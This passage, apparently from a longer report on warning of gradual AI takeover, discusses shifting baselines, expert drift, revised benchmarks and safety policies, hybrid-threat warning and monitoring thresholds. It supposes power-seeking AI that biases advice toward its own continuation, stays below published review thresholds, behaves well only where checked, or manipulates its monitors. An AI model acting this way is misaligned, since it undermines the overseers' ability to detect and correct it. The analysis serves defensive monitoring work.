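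Analysts could narrow it by choosing measures that have less in common. A timed exercise in which the retailer's staff take back the purchasing requires no AI grader, and its result should not jump merely because a new model has become popular. Analysts might learn more from it than from another ten series from the same developer.

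## Baselines that move with the change

The insurer's CUSUM alarm came in month 15 only because the analyst kept comparing new figures with the starting year. Analysts often use a more recent baseline, sometimes without realising it. The baseline may move because of how they calculate it, because people forget what used to be normal, because the people judging the evidence change their standards, or because somebody replaces the test or the rule.

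### Comparing with last year

Suppose the share of unread claims still rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month, with no random variation, and the analyst compares each month's share with the average of the previous twelve months. Many business reports use comparisons like this because a recent average takes account of a merger or a new type of policy, and because older records may no longer exist.

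The average now rises too. Once the rise has lasted a year, the average of the previous twelve months equals the value from six and a half months ago, so the latest reading is always 6.5 × 0.1, or 0.65, standard deviations above it. The table shows when each rule would raise an alarm, with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5 as before.

| Baseline | Largest gap, in standard deviations | Single-reading rule | CUSUM |
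|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year, kept fixed | No limit | Month 30 | Month 15 |
| Same month of the previous year | 1.2 | Never | Month 16 |
| Average of the previous 12 months | 0.65 | Never | Month 42 |

By month 42 the AI system settles 28.4 per cent of claims without anyone reading them, up from 23 per cent in month 15. Against the twelve-month average, the single-reading rule would raise an alarm only if the share rose by nearly one percentage point a month. If the readings included random variation of one standard deviation, chance would trigger an alarm about once in seven years. An analyst who investigated would find a figure slightly above last year's and would probably dismiss the alarm as false.

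CUSUM eventually detects the rise because the gap of 0.65 exceeds the 0.5 allowance that the analyst subtracts each month. If the share rose by 1.8 percentage points a year instead of 2.4, the gap would stay below 0.5 and the running total would remain at zero.

Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier seems almost as good as using a fixed baseline, but it is noisier because the difference between two readings varies about 1.4 times as much as a single reading. If the analyst raised *k* and *h* to allow for this, the alarm would come in month 24.

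A recent baseline can show whether growth has accelerated, but not how far a change has gone. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale has no fixed comparison year, so analysts who compared each year's incidents with the previous year's might call the situation stable for a decade while the count rose steadily.

### Forgetting what was normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay about a human version of this problem, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal. Stocks then fell, and the next generation treated the lower level as normal. Scientists therefore underestimated the total loss and chose poor targets for recovery. Pauly wanted them to treat old anecdotes about catches as evidence, because few other records went back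 far enough.

The essay proposed an idea without testing it. In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues tested for the syndrome by asking Yorkshire villagers about changes in local birds, and found that younger villagers knew less about which species had once been common. They distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what earlier conditions were like, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they experienced themselves. Personal amnesia limits the value of Pauly's anecdotes. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), one of the researchers warned that time can distort individual and collective memory, and that nothing could replace long-term independent monitoring. A later study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used large online questionnaires about ten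 British bird species. It also found evidence of the syndrome, but noted that little empirical work existed.

Generations can be short inside a company. A buyer who joined the retailer in its third year of using the AI system has never seen people do all the purchasing. If staff stay for four years on average, most of those who remember the old arrangement could be gone well before the end of the decade. The remaining staff might describe human purchasing as a backup procedure and be surprised to learn that it was once the whole department's job.

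People can also adjust without any turnover. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly Americans stopped remarking on unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016, tagged with locations in the continental United States, and used a word list to find those about weather. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the average for 1981 to 1990. Some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since then, so the researchers could compare people who had experienced several unusual years with people who had not.

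Unusually cold weather in a cold season at first led to more posts about the weather. After more than five years of the same cold anomalies, people no longer remarked on them. Hot, humid weather lost its novelty even faster, though that estimate was less precise. Overall, people seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and what they had experienced two to four years earlier counted most.

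Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because they had adapted and it no longer bothered them. They did this by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped commenting on conditions that still affected them. Similarly, if a company's staff stop complaining about depending on AI, they haven't necessarily solved the problem.

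Moore and colleagues then applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100, assuming high greenhouse gas emissions. The warming was very large compared with the fixed average for 1981 to 2010, but compared with the moving baseline, a typical year was only slightly warmer than expected and 26 per cent of years seemed cooler. This is much the same result as the insurer's gap of 0.65, but with a baseline estimated from human behaviour.

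It is unclear how far the five-year figure applies to AI. If people took five years to adjust and the slow period lasted only a year or so, as Christiano suggested, they would still find the change remarkable while it was happening. But people experience the third week of January once a year and may consult an AI adviser several times a day, so they could get used to AI much faster. The researchers studied only average temperatures, and thought people might be slower to get used to storms or floods. A dramatic AI incident might likewise stay memorable longer than a gradual change in who approves the orders.

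### When judges change their standards

Analysts can keep a perfect record of the past and still misjudge the present if their categories change. Suppose a team reads a sample of conversations with an AI adviser every year and counts those in which the adviser oversteps its role. The yearly counts will be misleading if the team's idea of overstepping changes.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed how easily a baseline can move. In their first experiment, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mixture showed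 no such shift.

The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they instructed students to judge the same colour the same way throughout. A $10 prize for each of the five most consistent students seems to have reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Similar shifts appeared when students judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical.

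All those experiments made the thing people were looking for less common. On a slow route, AI influence becomes more common, and only Levari and colleagues' fifth experiment tested an increase. As the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent, students' concept of blue narrowed, and they became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue.

An analyst affected in the same way would become more lenient as AI influence grew. In the first year, the analyst might think an AI adviser oversteps when it recommends a policy and also drafts the minister's announcement. A few years later, when half the sampled conversations contain something more extreme, the analyst might consider the same conversation routine. The team's count would then rise more slowly than the behaviour, and might not rise at all.

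This extrapolates a long way from a small experiment. The fifth study had usable results from only 22 students, some of whom saw a constant mixture. No study in the series tested how people judge threats or unethical proposals as these become more common. Analysts also have longer than half a second to examine a case and can consult a written definition. The experiment on research proposals suggests that slower, more conceptual judgements can shift too, but it tested only what happens when unethical proposals become less common.

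Feedback can change the result. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. The share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, people called more ambiguous dots blue, as in the original study. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results with feedback. Without feedback, the original effect appeared only when people had not already done the task with it.

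Analysts watching for a slow takeover get almost no feedback, because nobody can tell them whether a particular conversation was part of one. Their supervisors could provide some by mixing in practice cases that have agreed answers. Lyu and colleagues found that feedback replaced one bias with its opposite, which suggests caution. It would probably be safest to keep the mix of practice cases the same every year, so that analysts do not adjust their judgments as it changes.

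An AI grader has an advantage here if it grades each conversation separately, with no memory of the others. Earlier conversations then cannot shift its standard, which stays the same until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

### Did experts become stricter about democracy?

Political scientists have argued about nearly the same problem. V-Dem's expert-based democracy scores declined modestly over the decade to 2021. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in measures that required little judgement and mostly did not find it. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments were jailing more journalists, but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008. An index of the factual measures generally kept rising after 2000.

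Little and Meng suggested two explanations. Experts might have become stricter, perhaps because news coverage of democratic decline had increased or expectations had risen, or leaders might have turned to subtler methods that factual measures miss. Little and Meng thought changing standards probably explained at least part of the difference. This would fit the main result of the dot experiments. Crude violations such as banning opposition parties became much rarer in the 1990s, and experts might then have begun to treat lesser abuses as serious.

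V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They pointed out that their experts answer narrow questions, for example about election violence, by choosing from defined answers, rather than rating "democracy" itself. Most of the experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate, and a statistical model corrects for those who are unusually strict or lenient. The researchers said their own tests had found no evidence of growing pessimism, and they criticised the factual index for omitting much of what most scholars mean by democracy. They also noted that recent declines are hard to see in one-year comparisons but clearer over ten years, as one would expect of a slow change.

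However, they accepted that their model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They also reported that experts rating the years from 1789 to 1920 tend to be less strict than those rating the present, probably because they have different cases in mind. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates going back to 1900, which should give them a longer frame of reference.

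Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) then surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who had worked on the 2024 round, for *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They found that 88 per cent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and that those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about the country they rated. To test whether one view caused the other, the researchers asked a random half about the world first. These experts rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means no change. The difference was not statistically significant.

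The survey also asked about local restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Experts who had just thought about the state of the world rated restaurant trends 0.63 instead of 0.71, a significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues concluded that global pessimism can affect experts' opinions, but apparently not in their own field.

This seems too reassuring. The uncertainty range for the democracy result ran from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so it included an effect as large as the one on restaurants. The experiment also tested whether one question influences another a moment later, and standards could drift over ten years even if such a brief reminder had no effect. The survey does weaken the claim that gloom about the world accounts for the whole decline, particularly because experts' actual ratings followed their views of their own country more closely than their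 views of the world. Little and Meng have less direct evidence on their side, and they acknowledged in a rejoinder, *What we do and do not know about democratic backsliding*, that they had not directly tested for bias among the experts.

Experts who judge AI influence could become more lenient as they get used to it, or stricter after alarming news. Collecting factual counts alongside their judgements would help, because a growing gap between the two would be a reason to investigate. The gap would not show whether the experts' standards had changed or the behaviour had become subtler. The same question is still unresolved in research on democracy.

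### When the test reaches its limit

AI changes quickly enough that tests often become obsolete within a year or two. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

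In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours, more than three working weeks, within a year. A test that is unreliable above 16 hours might give similar results for a model with a 16-hour horizon and one with a 128-hour horizon.

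The retailer's count stopped at 200 product lines because the process had finished, but METR's measurement reached a limit while the capability it measured could still grow. Someone who saw only a flat line on a chart could not tell these situations apart and might mistake either for a slowdown.

Longer tasks would solve the immediate problem, but new results would no longer be directly comparable with earlier ones. The new tasks might involve different kinds of work, and METR would have to estimate how long people need for them. If the next model then appeared to have a horizon of 60 hours, some of the increase could come from the change in tasks.

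There is still a strong case for such revisions. A consistent series is useless if it can no longer measure what matters, and it can also be consistently wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling problem, and the correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Keeping the error for the sake of comparability would have been perverse. Readers only had to avoid comparing an older model's January figure with a newer model's corrected one, because that comparison would have made progress look slower than it was.

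### When the rule is rewritten

Companies also revise the rules by which others judge them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's own commitments on the safeguards its models require. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy and based it on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

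An outsider who counted breaches of the policy might find none before or after February. But conduct that would have broken the old rule could comply with the new one, so the two counts would not be comparable.

Anthropic's defenders could argue that if the company paused alone, less careful rivals might take the lead, which would make nobody safer. A promise the company would probably not keep also gives outsiders a false sense of security, and replacing it openly is more honest than quietly ignoring it. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's risk reports, as METR did later in the year.

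Critics can reply that a pause rule is most useful when pausing is expensive, and that competition will be as good a reason to relax the next version as it was for this one. If people compare each version only with the previous one, each revision may look fairly small even if the final policy is far weaker than the first.

One rewrite cannot show which side is right about the trend. Anthropic announced this change publicly and reporters noticed, so it was not concealed. The revision may have been justified, but it moved the baseline either way. Analysts could keep applying the old policy on paper, recording what it would have required for each major decision. How often that differed from what the new policy required would show how much the company's standard had changed.

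### Keeping a baseline still

The simplest remedy for a moving statistic is to choose a reference year, publish it and keep using it. Each month, the insurer can report both the gap from last year and the gap from the reference year. This takes almost no extra work once the reference data exist.

Baseline data may be difficult to get, because few organisations took measurements before they began to depend on AI. Some could reconstruct a baseline from old records. The retailer's order records would probably show how many people placed orders in 2021, how large the orders were and how often a manager refused one, and they would be more reliable than the memories of long-serving staff. They would not show what buyers discussed or how they reached their decisions, so nobody could reconstruct a baseline for persuasion from them.

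Researchers can check whether judges' standards have changed by mixing old cases with new ones. Suppose a team reads 100 conversations in 2026 and flags 30 as worrying. In 2029 it rereads them mixed with 100 new conversations, without knowing which are old. It flags 30 of the new conversations, the same number as in 2026, but only 21 of the old ones, so the team has become more lenient. If it has become lenient to the same degree about the new conversations, it would have flagged about 43 of them by its 2026 standard.

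The judges must not know which cases are old. V-Dem lacks this safeguard when it asks experts to rate earlier dates, since an expert rating 1935 knows what happened in 1939. Hiding the date of an AI conversation is difficult because the model's style or a reference to the news can reveal it. Editing out such clues takes time and may remove relevant evidence. Anthropic also doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so a permanent archive would need users' consent, and those who consent may not be typical.

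People who use little AI can serve as a control group. If the views of officials who consult an AI adviser move by 6 points over three years, while those of similar officials without one move by 4, the adviser may account for the 2-point difference. Moore and colleagues used much the same logic when they compared places that had warmed at different rates. Some people who use little AI could also act as judges, since they may have kept an older sense of what is normal.

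Control groups become less useful as AI spreads. People who avoid AI in 2029 may be unusual in other ways, and they will still read reports that colleagues wrote with its help. If this indirect influence caused 1 of the 4 points, the adviser's true effect on its users would be 3. An organisation could keep one office free of AI for comparison, which would also preserve some of its skills. That office would be slower and more expensive, so its managers would probably have to defend it at every budget review.

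When a test changes, researchers can use the old and new versions side by side for a while. Similarly, when statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they use a period of overlap to join the two series. METR could run older models on any new set of tasks. If they scored the same on the old and new sets, a higher score for the newest model would be easier to trust. The same method works for graders. Before replacing the model that rates its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic could have the old and new models rate the same month's work.

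Researchers have to start running the old and new tests side by side before the old one stops working. Once every new model is above 16 hours, the old tasks can't help connect the two series, and researchers have to rely on older models that developers may have withdrawn. Running everything on both tests takes money and staff time that could go into better tests, but a short overlap on a sample would often be enough.

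### When a fixed baseline misleads

A fixed baseline can be wrong from the start. If the insurer's reference year included a flood that led to thousands of unusual claims, people may have read far more claims than usual that year. Every later year would then look more automated than it should. If the insurer began measuring after two years of rapid delegation, later years would look less automated than they should, because the baseline would already include much of the change. Averaging several years would reduce the flood's effect but wouldn't correct for the late start.

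A fixed baseline can also become outdated. In the early twentieth century, human operators connected many telephone calls by hand. Compared with a 1920 baseline, call routing is now almost entirely automated, and no telephone company could quickly staff the switchboards again. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the old baseline is no longer useful for judging danger. Some of today's delegation to AI will probably look like this in twenty years, and an alarm that treated all of it as a loss of control would sound permanently. People would learn to ignore the alarm and might then miss a real problem.

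Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper's idea of a ripe banana should change with the bananas available, but a police officer's idea of assault should not expand when violent crime becomes rare. Similarly, expectations about how quickly an AI adviser should answer can reasonably change with the technology, but the standard for whether it is deceiving people should stay the same. Many measures fall between these two cases, including the share of orders that nobody approves, which matters less if the system is reliable and people can easily take over.

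When analysts move a baseline, they could publish the date and the reason and continue the old series for a few years. Preferably, the organisation being measured should not make the decision, because it would benefit from a more lenient baseline.

Some measures need no historical baseline. The retailer's managers can compare the eighteen months retraining would take with the three weeks their stock would last, without knowing what was normal in 2021. The gap is just as dangerous if every competitor has the same one.

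## Telling a slow takeover from ordinary adoption

The retailer's eighteen-month gap would look the same whether its AI system was quietly gathering power or was just good at purchasing. The managers would want to know which, because they could leave a harmless system running while new buyers trained but would want to restrict a hostile one quickly.

### One rise, two explanations

Between months 6 and 18, the number of the retailer's product lines that the system bought rose from 45 to 170. Suppose a rise that large has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the system is seeking power, and an 80 per cent chance if people simply find it useful. The diagnosticity of the rise is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1, so it would barely change the view of an analyst who initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance of power-seeking. Measuring the rise more precisely would hardly help, since it is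 likely under both explanations.

The analyst needs observations that are much more likely under one explanation than the other. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Observation | Chance if the system seeks power | Chance if it is merely useful | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gains 125 product lines in a year | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Its influence grows where nobody asked for it | 40% | 10% | 4 |
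| Its advice favours its own continuation | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Lines that people take back soon return to it | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |

If the observations are independent, then by Bayes' rule, seeing all four would raise the analyst's suspicion from 1 per cent to about 29 per cent. Seeing the rise but looking for the other three signs and finding none would lower it to about 0.3 per cent.

How the analyst checks for each sign matters a lot. Suppose the retailer bought the system to place orders, but it starts advising managers on which shops to close. A buyer may have asked for this, or a software update may have added it, and the retailer's records might show which.

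The analyst could check whether the system's advice favours its own continuation by comparing its answers to two similar questions. One might be about the cost of training new buyers, who could replace the system, and the other about the cost of training warehouse staff, who could not. If the system estimates the warehouse cost accurately but overestimates the buyer cost by 50 per cent, general inaccuracy is a poor explanation for the error.

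The fourth sign is weak as the table states it. If the retailer takes ten lines back and the system has them again by spring, managers may have compared the costs and changed their minds. The sign would be stronger if nobody had decided to return the lines to the system, or if managers had relied on a report in which the system exaggerated the buyers' mistakes.

A third possible explanation for the signs is that the vendor wants to sell more software. Such a vendor might well design a product that offers unrequested services and is difficult to leave. Suppose the analyst initially gives this explanation a 10 per cent probability and thinks it makes all four observations as likely as power-seeking does. After the four observations, the probability of power-seeking is only about 8 per cent, and that of a pushy vendor is about 76 per cent.

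The analyst might tell these two apart by seeing how the system responds to a proposed upgrade. The vendor would want to sell the retailer next year's model, so a system that argued against its own replacement would be acting against the vendor's interests too. A lack of objection would prove little, because a power-seeking system might expect its successor to share its aims.

Realistic percentages would be hard to get. Researchers could measure how often ordinary systems offer unrequested advice by observing many of them. For the power-seeking column, they would probably have to deliberately train systems to seek influence, and these might behave differently from a system that came to seek it by accident. A system that gained influence by doing its job well, as in Christiano's account, might also go for years without showing any of the last three signs.

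### Hybrid threats as a precedent

Governments already try to detect campaigns that look like ordinary life. A briefing for the European Parliament, *EU response to hybrid threats* (Tóthová and Engel, 2026), describes hybrid threats as combinations of political, economic, cyber, information and military tools that hostile actors keep below the threshold of armed conflict. Hostile acts of this kind can be hard to tell from accidents. For example, a ship that drags its anchor across an undersea cable does the same damage whether it does so by accident or on orders. The Norwegian Government's *A civil society that is resilient to hybrid threats* adds that these campaigns are hard to recognise because they mix legal and illegal acts over a long time.

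Cullen (2018), in *Hybrid threats as a new ‘wicked problem’ for early warning*, argued that states create this ambiguity on purpose and design their campaigns to fall below the target's "detection and response thresholds". Cold War analysts could ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the enemy was fuelling its missiles. Political and economic indicators are less diagnostic, Cullen wrote, because they are consistent with many threatening and harmless futures at once. For example, a foreign company that buys a port may want leverage over the host country, or its motives may be purely commercial. He thought analysts would often not understand, or even notice, a hybrid threat until its effects had begun.

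Part of his remedy was for analysts to "look at ourselves", searching their own society for anomalies as well as watching the adversary. This advice suits the slow routes to AI takeover, where most of the evidence is inside the organisations that use AI. It improves the chances of seeing a change but does little to help analysts tell a takeover from ordinary adoption, since a company that discovers it has lost its buyers still doesn't know whether anyone wanted that to happen.

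Sebastiaan Rietjens, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, argued in *A warning system for hybrid threats* (2020) that with hybrid threats, the evidence policymakers talk about piecing together is missing. Some events are too minor to cross the threshold, deception makes others look like something else, and encryption makes others unreadable. Creeping delegation mostly has the first problem, because nobody files a report when a manager starts approving orders without reading them.

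Rietjens also wrote that warning scholars want an indicator to be predictive, diagnostic, unambiguous and collectible. He said Cold War indicators largely met these requirements, while indicators of hybrid threats often do not. He still believed a warning system for hybrid threats was possible if governments redesigned it. By the same requirements, the retailer's count of product lines is easy to collect and reasonably unambiguous, but barely diagnostic.

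*Countering Hybrid Warfare* (2019), a handbook from a defence research programme called the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), sets out a redesign of this kind. It separates monitoring from discovery. In monitoring, analysts work from a list of things they expect an attacker might do. In discovery, they look for anomalies that nobody thought to list, then work out what they mean. The handbook describes four national experiments, two in monitoring and two in discovery.

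| Country | Method | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Start from the country's own critical vulnerabilities, guess who might exploit them, and write indicators linking the two | Monitoring |
| United States | Add indicators for hostile behaviour that analysts had considered too minor to watch | Monitoring |
| Finland | Have a few analysts in the Prime Minister's office collect reports of anything unusual from ministries and companies, however trivial | Discovery |
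| United Kingdom | Score open-source reports by multiplying the level of influence by its impact, and compare the total with a normal baseline | Discovery |

For AI, monitoring would use lists of indicators, such as the seven in the Institute for Security and Technology's framework. Discovery might follow the Finnish model. For example, a hospital, a bank and a port could each report that their AI systems had begun to recommend the same supplier. This would mean little to any one of them, but a small central team might see the pattern and ask why.

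The team would also find many meaningless patterns. If 500 organisations each reported two oddities a month, the team would have nearly 500,000 possible pairs of reports to compare. Even if only one pair in 10,000 looked alike by coincidence, the team would find about 50 false matches every month. Discovery can suggest what to investigate, but analysts would still need diagnostic observations to decide whether a match mattered.

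The three publications agree on most points, but they are not independent. Cullen was a project lead in the programme that produced the handbook, the handbook cites his paper, and Rietjens wrote explicitly to develop Cullen's argument.

### How hybrid warning has performed since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European governments a severe test of these ideas. Tables of attacks are now easy to find, but no government seems to have published how many attacks its analysts foresaw, how many they missed, or how often they raised false alarms.

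Tóthová and Engel report that Russian hybrid attacks in Europe quadrupled between 2022 and 2023 and tripled in the following year, a twelvefold rise in two years. They also cite 152 physical incidents attributable to Russia between January 2022 and February 2026. These figures suggest that Europe did not deter Russia, but they are little evidence of how well warning worked. The count could have been the same whether a warning service had predicted every incident or none, and some of the increase may come from investigators getting better at recognising sabotage.

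Official accounts of warning bodies mostly describe the bodies' activities. Under a 2016 plan, the EU set up a Hybrid Fusion Cell to combine secret and public information for early warning. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that in 2025 it launched another centre to track foreign information manipulation and expanded its early warning work. Yet in 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, was still calling for a stronger ability to assess and analyse hybrid threats.

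Outside assessments have been fairly critical. Csernatoni and Wanless found in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that many European governments had created offices for hybrid threats, but that most of these offices lacked the capacity and authority to assess the threats systematically. The National Audit Office of Norway concluded in *Resource utilisation and efficiency in the Norwegian Police Security Service* that the domestic security service was not organised effectively enough for current threats. The service had itself reported a gap between the threats and its capacity, and the auditors criticised the justice ministry for doing too little about it.

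*Transatlantic Security Institutions and Hybrid Threats* (Polianskii, 2025) lists difficulty in attributing attacks among the gaps that remain in NATO and the EU. Part of the difficulty may be political. In an exercise MCDC ran for its handbook, participants held back from naming the attacker because of the political consequences, even when they had the technical means to do so. An AI developer might be similarly reluctant to name its own product if its records pointed to it.

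*Alone we stand*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives one clear example of success, in which Dutch military intelligence uncovered a Russian cyber operation. Other successes may be secret, so the public record probably makes intelligence services look worse than they are. Pawlak (2026), in *Hybrid Threats, Accountability, and Resilience*, argues that infrastructure operators, banks, election monitors and community groups often notice weak signals before governments do. He adds that local authorities are often the first to feel the pressure, but EU information-sharing only partly includes them. For AI, the people placed to notice early would be the retailer's remaining buyers and the nurses who work from an automated rota.

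Canada has gone further than most countries in writing down when to warn the public. Under the Government of Canada's *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, created in 2019, a panel of senior public servants decides during an election campaign whether to tell the public about interference. Either "a single incident or an accumulation of incidents" can meet the threshold, so the panel can add up small events.

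The panel made no announcement during the 2021 election. Morris Rosenberg, a former civil servant, reviewed its work for the Government of Canada. In his report, he describes the protocol as having a very narrow scope and a very high threshold. He concluded that it had worked well overall, according to paNOW's *Foreign interference protocol worked well in 2021 election, says new report* (2023).

The panel's silence is weak evidence for checking that conclusion, because the panel would have said nothing whether there had been little interference or a good deal that stayed below a very high threshold.

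Hybrid-threat warning therefore offers AI analysts some sensible methods but little evidence that they work. European analysts also usually have the advantage of a prime suspect, which AI analysts may lack. But a March 2026 EEAS report cited by Tóthová and Engel attributed only 29 per cent of information manipulation to Russia and 6 per cent to China, leaving about two-thirds attributed to other actors or to nobody.

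### What a published threshold tells an opponent

MCDC advises governments to weigh stating their thresholds for a response clearly against keeping them ambiguous. Clear red lines help prevent miscalculation, but they also show an opponent what won't trigger a response, which can encourage aggression just below the line. Hidden or vague lines may deter an opponent who can't be sure what is safe, but they are easier to cross by mistake.

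The follow-up handbook, MCDC's *Countering Hybrid Warfare 3*, describes four successive thresholds. An attacker tries to avoid detection, then to avoid being understood, then to prevent a decision, and finally to prevent an effective response. The second threshold is probably the most important on the slow routes to AI takeover, because people can see that AI is doing more of the work but don't agree on what it means.

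AI systems could learn about published thresholds from the laws and safety policies in their training data. Whether a system would act on that knowledge depends on whether it is seeking power. Vendors and managers can read the same rules, and they have ordinary reasons to stay below a threshold that would trigger an expensive review.

Publishing a threshold does no harm if everything below it is tolerable, as with driving just under the speed limit. It becomes a problem when small amounts below the threshold add up. If a regulator reviews any company whose share of AI-approved spending rises by more than 5 percentage points in a year, a company whose share rises by 4 points a year would add 40 points in a decade without triggering a review.

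A cumulative limit would largely solve this. If the regulator also reviewed any company that had risen more than 15 points since a fixed starting year, the same company would face a review in year four, when it reached 16. The regulator could safely publish this limit, because a company that deliberately avoided exceeding it would have kept its total rise to 15 points or less. However, the limit covers only the quantity the regulator measures. It would also weaken if every review reset the count to zero, because the company could then add 16 points every four years with official approval.

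Another option is to keep the threshold secret, but then outsiders cannot tell whether officials raised an alarm when they should have or quietly changed the threshold to avoid an inconvenient one. Canada has faced a similar complaint even though its protocol is public, because the wording leaves so much to the panel's judgement. Rosenberg recommended telling Canadians more about what the panel would consider cause for concern, and studying whether to lower the threshold, according to infonews.ca's *Clarify when to tell Canadians of election interference, evaluation recommends*. Secrecy may also be temporary, because an opponent can learn a good deal about a hidden threshold by probing it. Tóthová and Engel report that analysts have described recent attacks as probes that test how quickly Europeans detect and react.

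A regulator could also vary the threshold. It might announce that the threshold for review will be between 40 and 60 per cent of spending, and have an independent auditor draw the exact figure at random each year. A company that wanted to be certain of avoiding a review would have to stay below 40 per cent. But a company at 50 per cent might face a review one year and not the next, or face one when an identical competitor did not, and the regulator would have to defend this in court.

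The auditor could restore some of the lost accountability by publishing each year's figure after the year ends, so that anyone could check whether the regulator had acted on it. Canada does something similar after elections. The Government of Canada's *Retrospective report on the 45th general election* (2025) sets out the panel's deliberations during the campaign, and the election security task force released a public version of its after-action report for the first time. Delayed disclosure works less well for a slow route to takeover, because no event like an election day marks when the facts become safe to publish.

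How much to keep secret should depend on whether an opponent is likely. If the main danger is that well-meaning managers delegate too much, hiding the threshold only makes it harder for them to comply. It makes more sense to publish the main limits, including the cumulative ones, and leave some inspections unannounced in case a system or vendor behaves well only where it expects to be checked.

### Analysts who depend on what they watch

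People who monitor AI may well get their daily summaries from the systems they are monitoring, or from other versions of the same model, whereas Cold War analysts did not get theirs from the Soviet general staff. Monitoring without any help from AI would be impractical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one investigator about 29 working weeks to review at one minute each.

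First, the selection of what the analysts read can mislead them. Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 conversations and passes the 100 most worrying to human analysts. If a fault or a hidden aim gives the system a blind spot, the analysts will never see the conversations that would reveal it. They can protect themselves by also reading a random sample of the rejected conversations. If 99 of the 9,900 rejected conversations were worrying, a sample of 200 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If only ten were worrying, the chance would be 18 per cent, so sampling is much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones.

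A second AI system from another developer could check the first one's sorting. This would help to the extent that the two had different faults, but they may have the same faults if their developers trained them on much the same text. Rietjens raised the related problem that many machine-learning models for predicting hybrid threats produce correlations without explanations, so analysts have little idea what to do about a prediction. He recommended using these models alongside indicators that people had worked out by reasoning.

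Analysts could also come to share a system's view of itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns that highly advanced future systems might manipulate insufficiently informed people into giving them more access and authority. Analysts are better informed than most users, but they also spend more time with the systems. Nobody seems to have tested whether long exposure makes them less suspicious.

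Analysts could easily start by recording their judgement of each case before and after consulting an AI system. Suppose they changed their minds about 30 cases in 100, and became less worried in 27 of those 30. The system might have talked them out of justified concern, or it might have corrected a tendency to overestimate threats. To find out which, supervisors could include practice cases with agreed answers and check whether the system's advice made the analysts more accurate. This test would not cover the subtle cases, where persuasion would matter most, because they have no agreed answers.

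People outside the analytical staff could provide a further check. Rietjens wanted warning services to take more notice of "everyday knowledge" from people on the ground, and the retailer's buyers would know if the system had started to favour odd suppliers. They might exaggerate because they fear for their jobs, but their bias would differ from that of an analyst who relied on the system every day, so a disagreement between the two would be worth investigating.

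### Warning of intent or of vulnerability

All these difficulties come from trying to find out whether someone or something means harm. MCDC likewise defines warning intelligence as the detection of developments that forewarn of "hostile actions or intent". The alternative is to warn whenever people can no longer withstand a hostile act or a serious failure, whatever caused that vulnerability.

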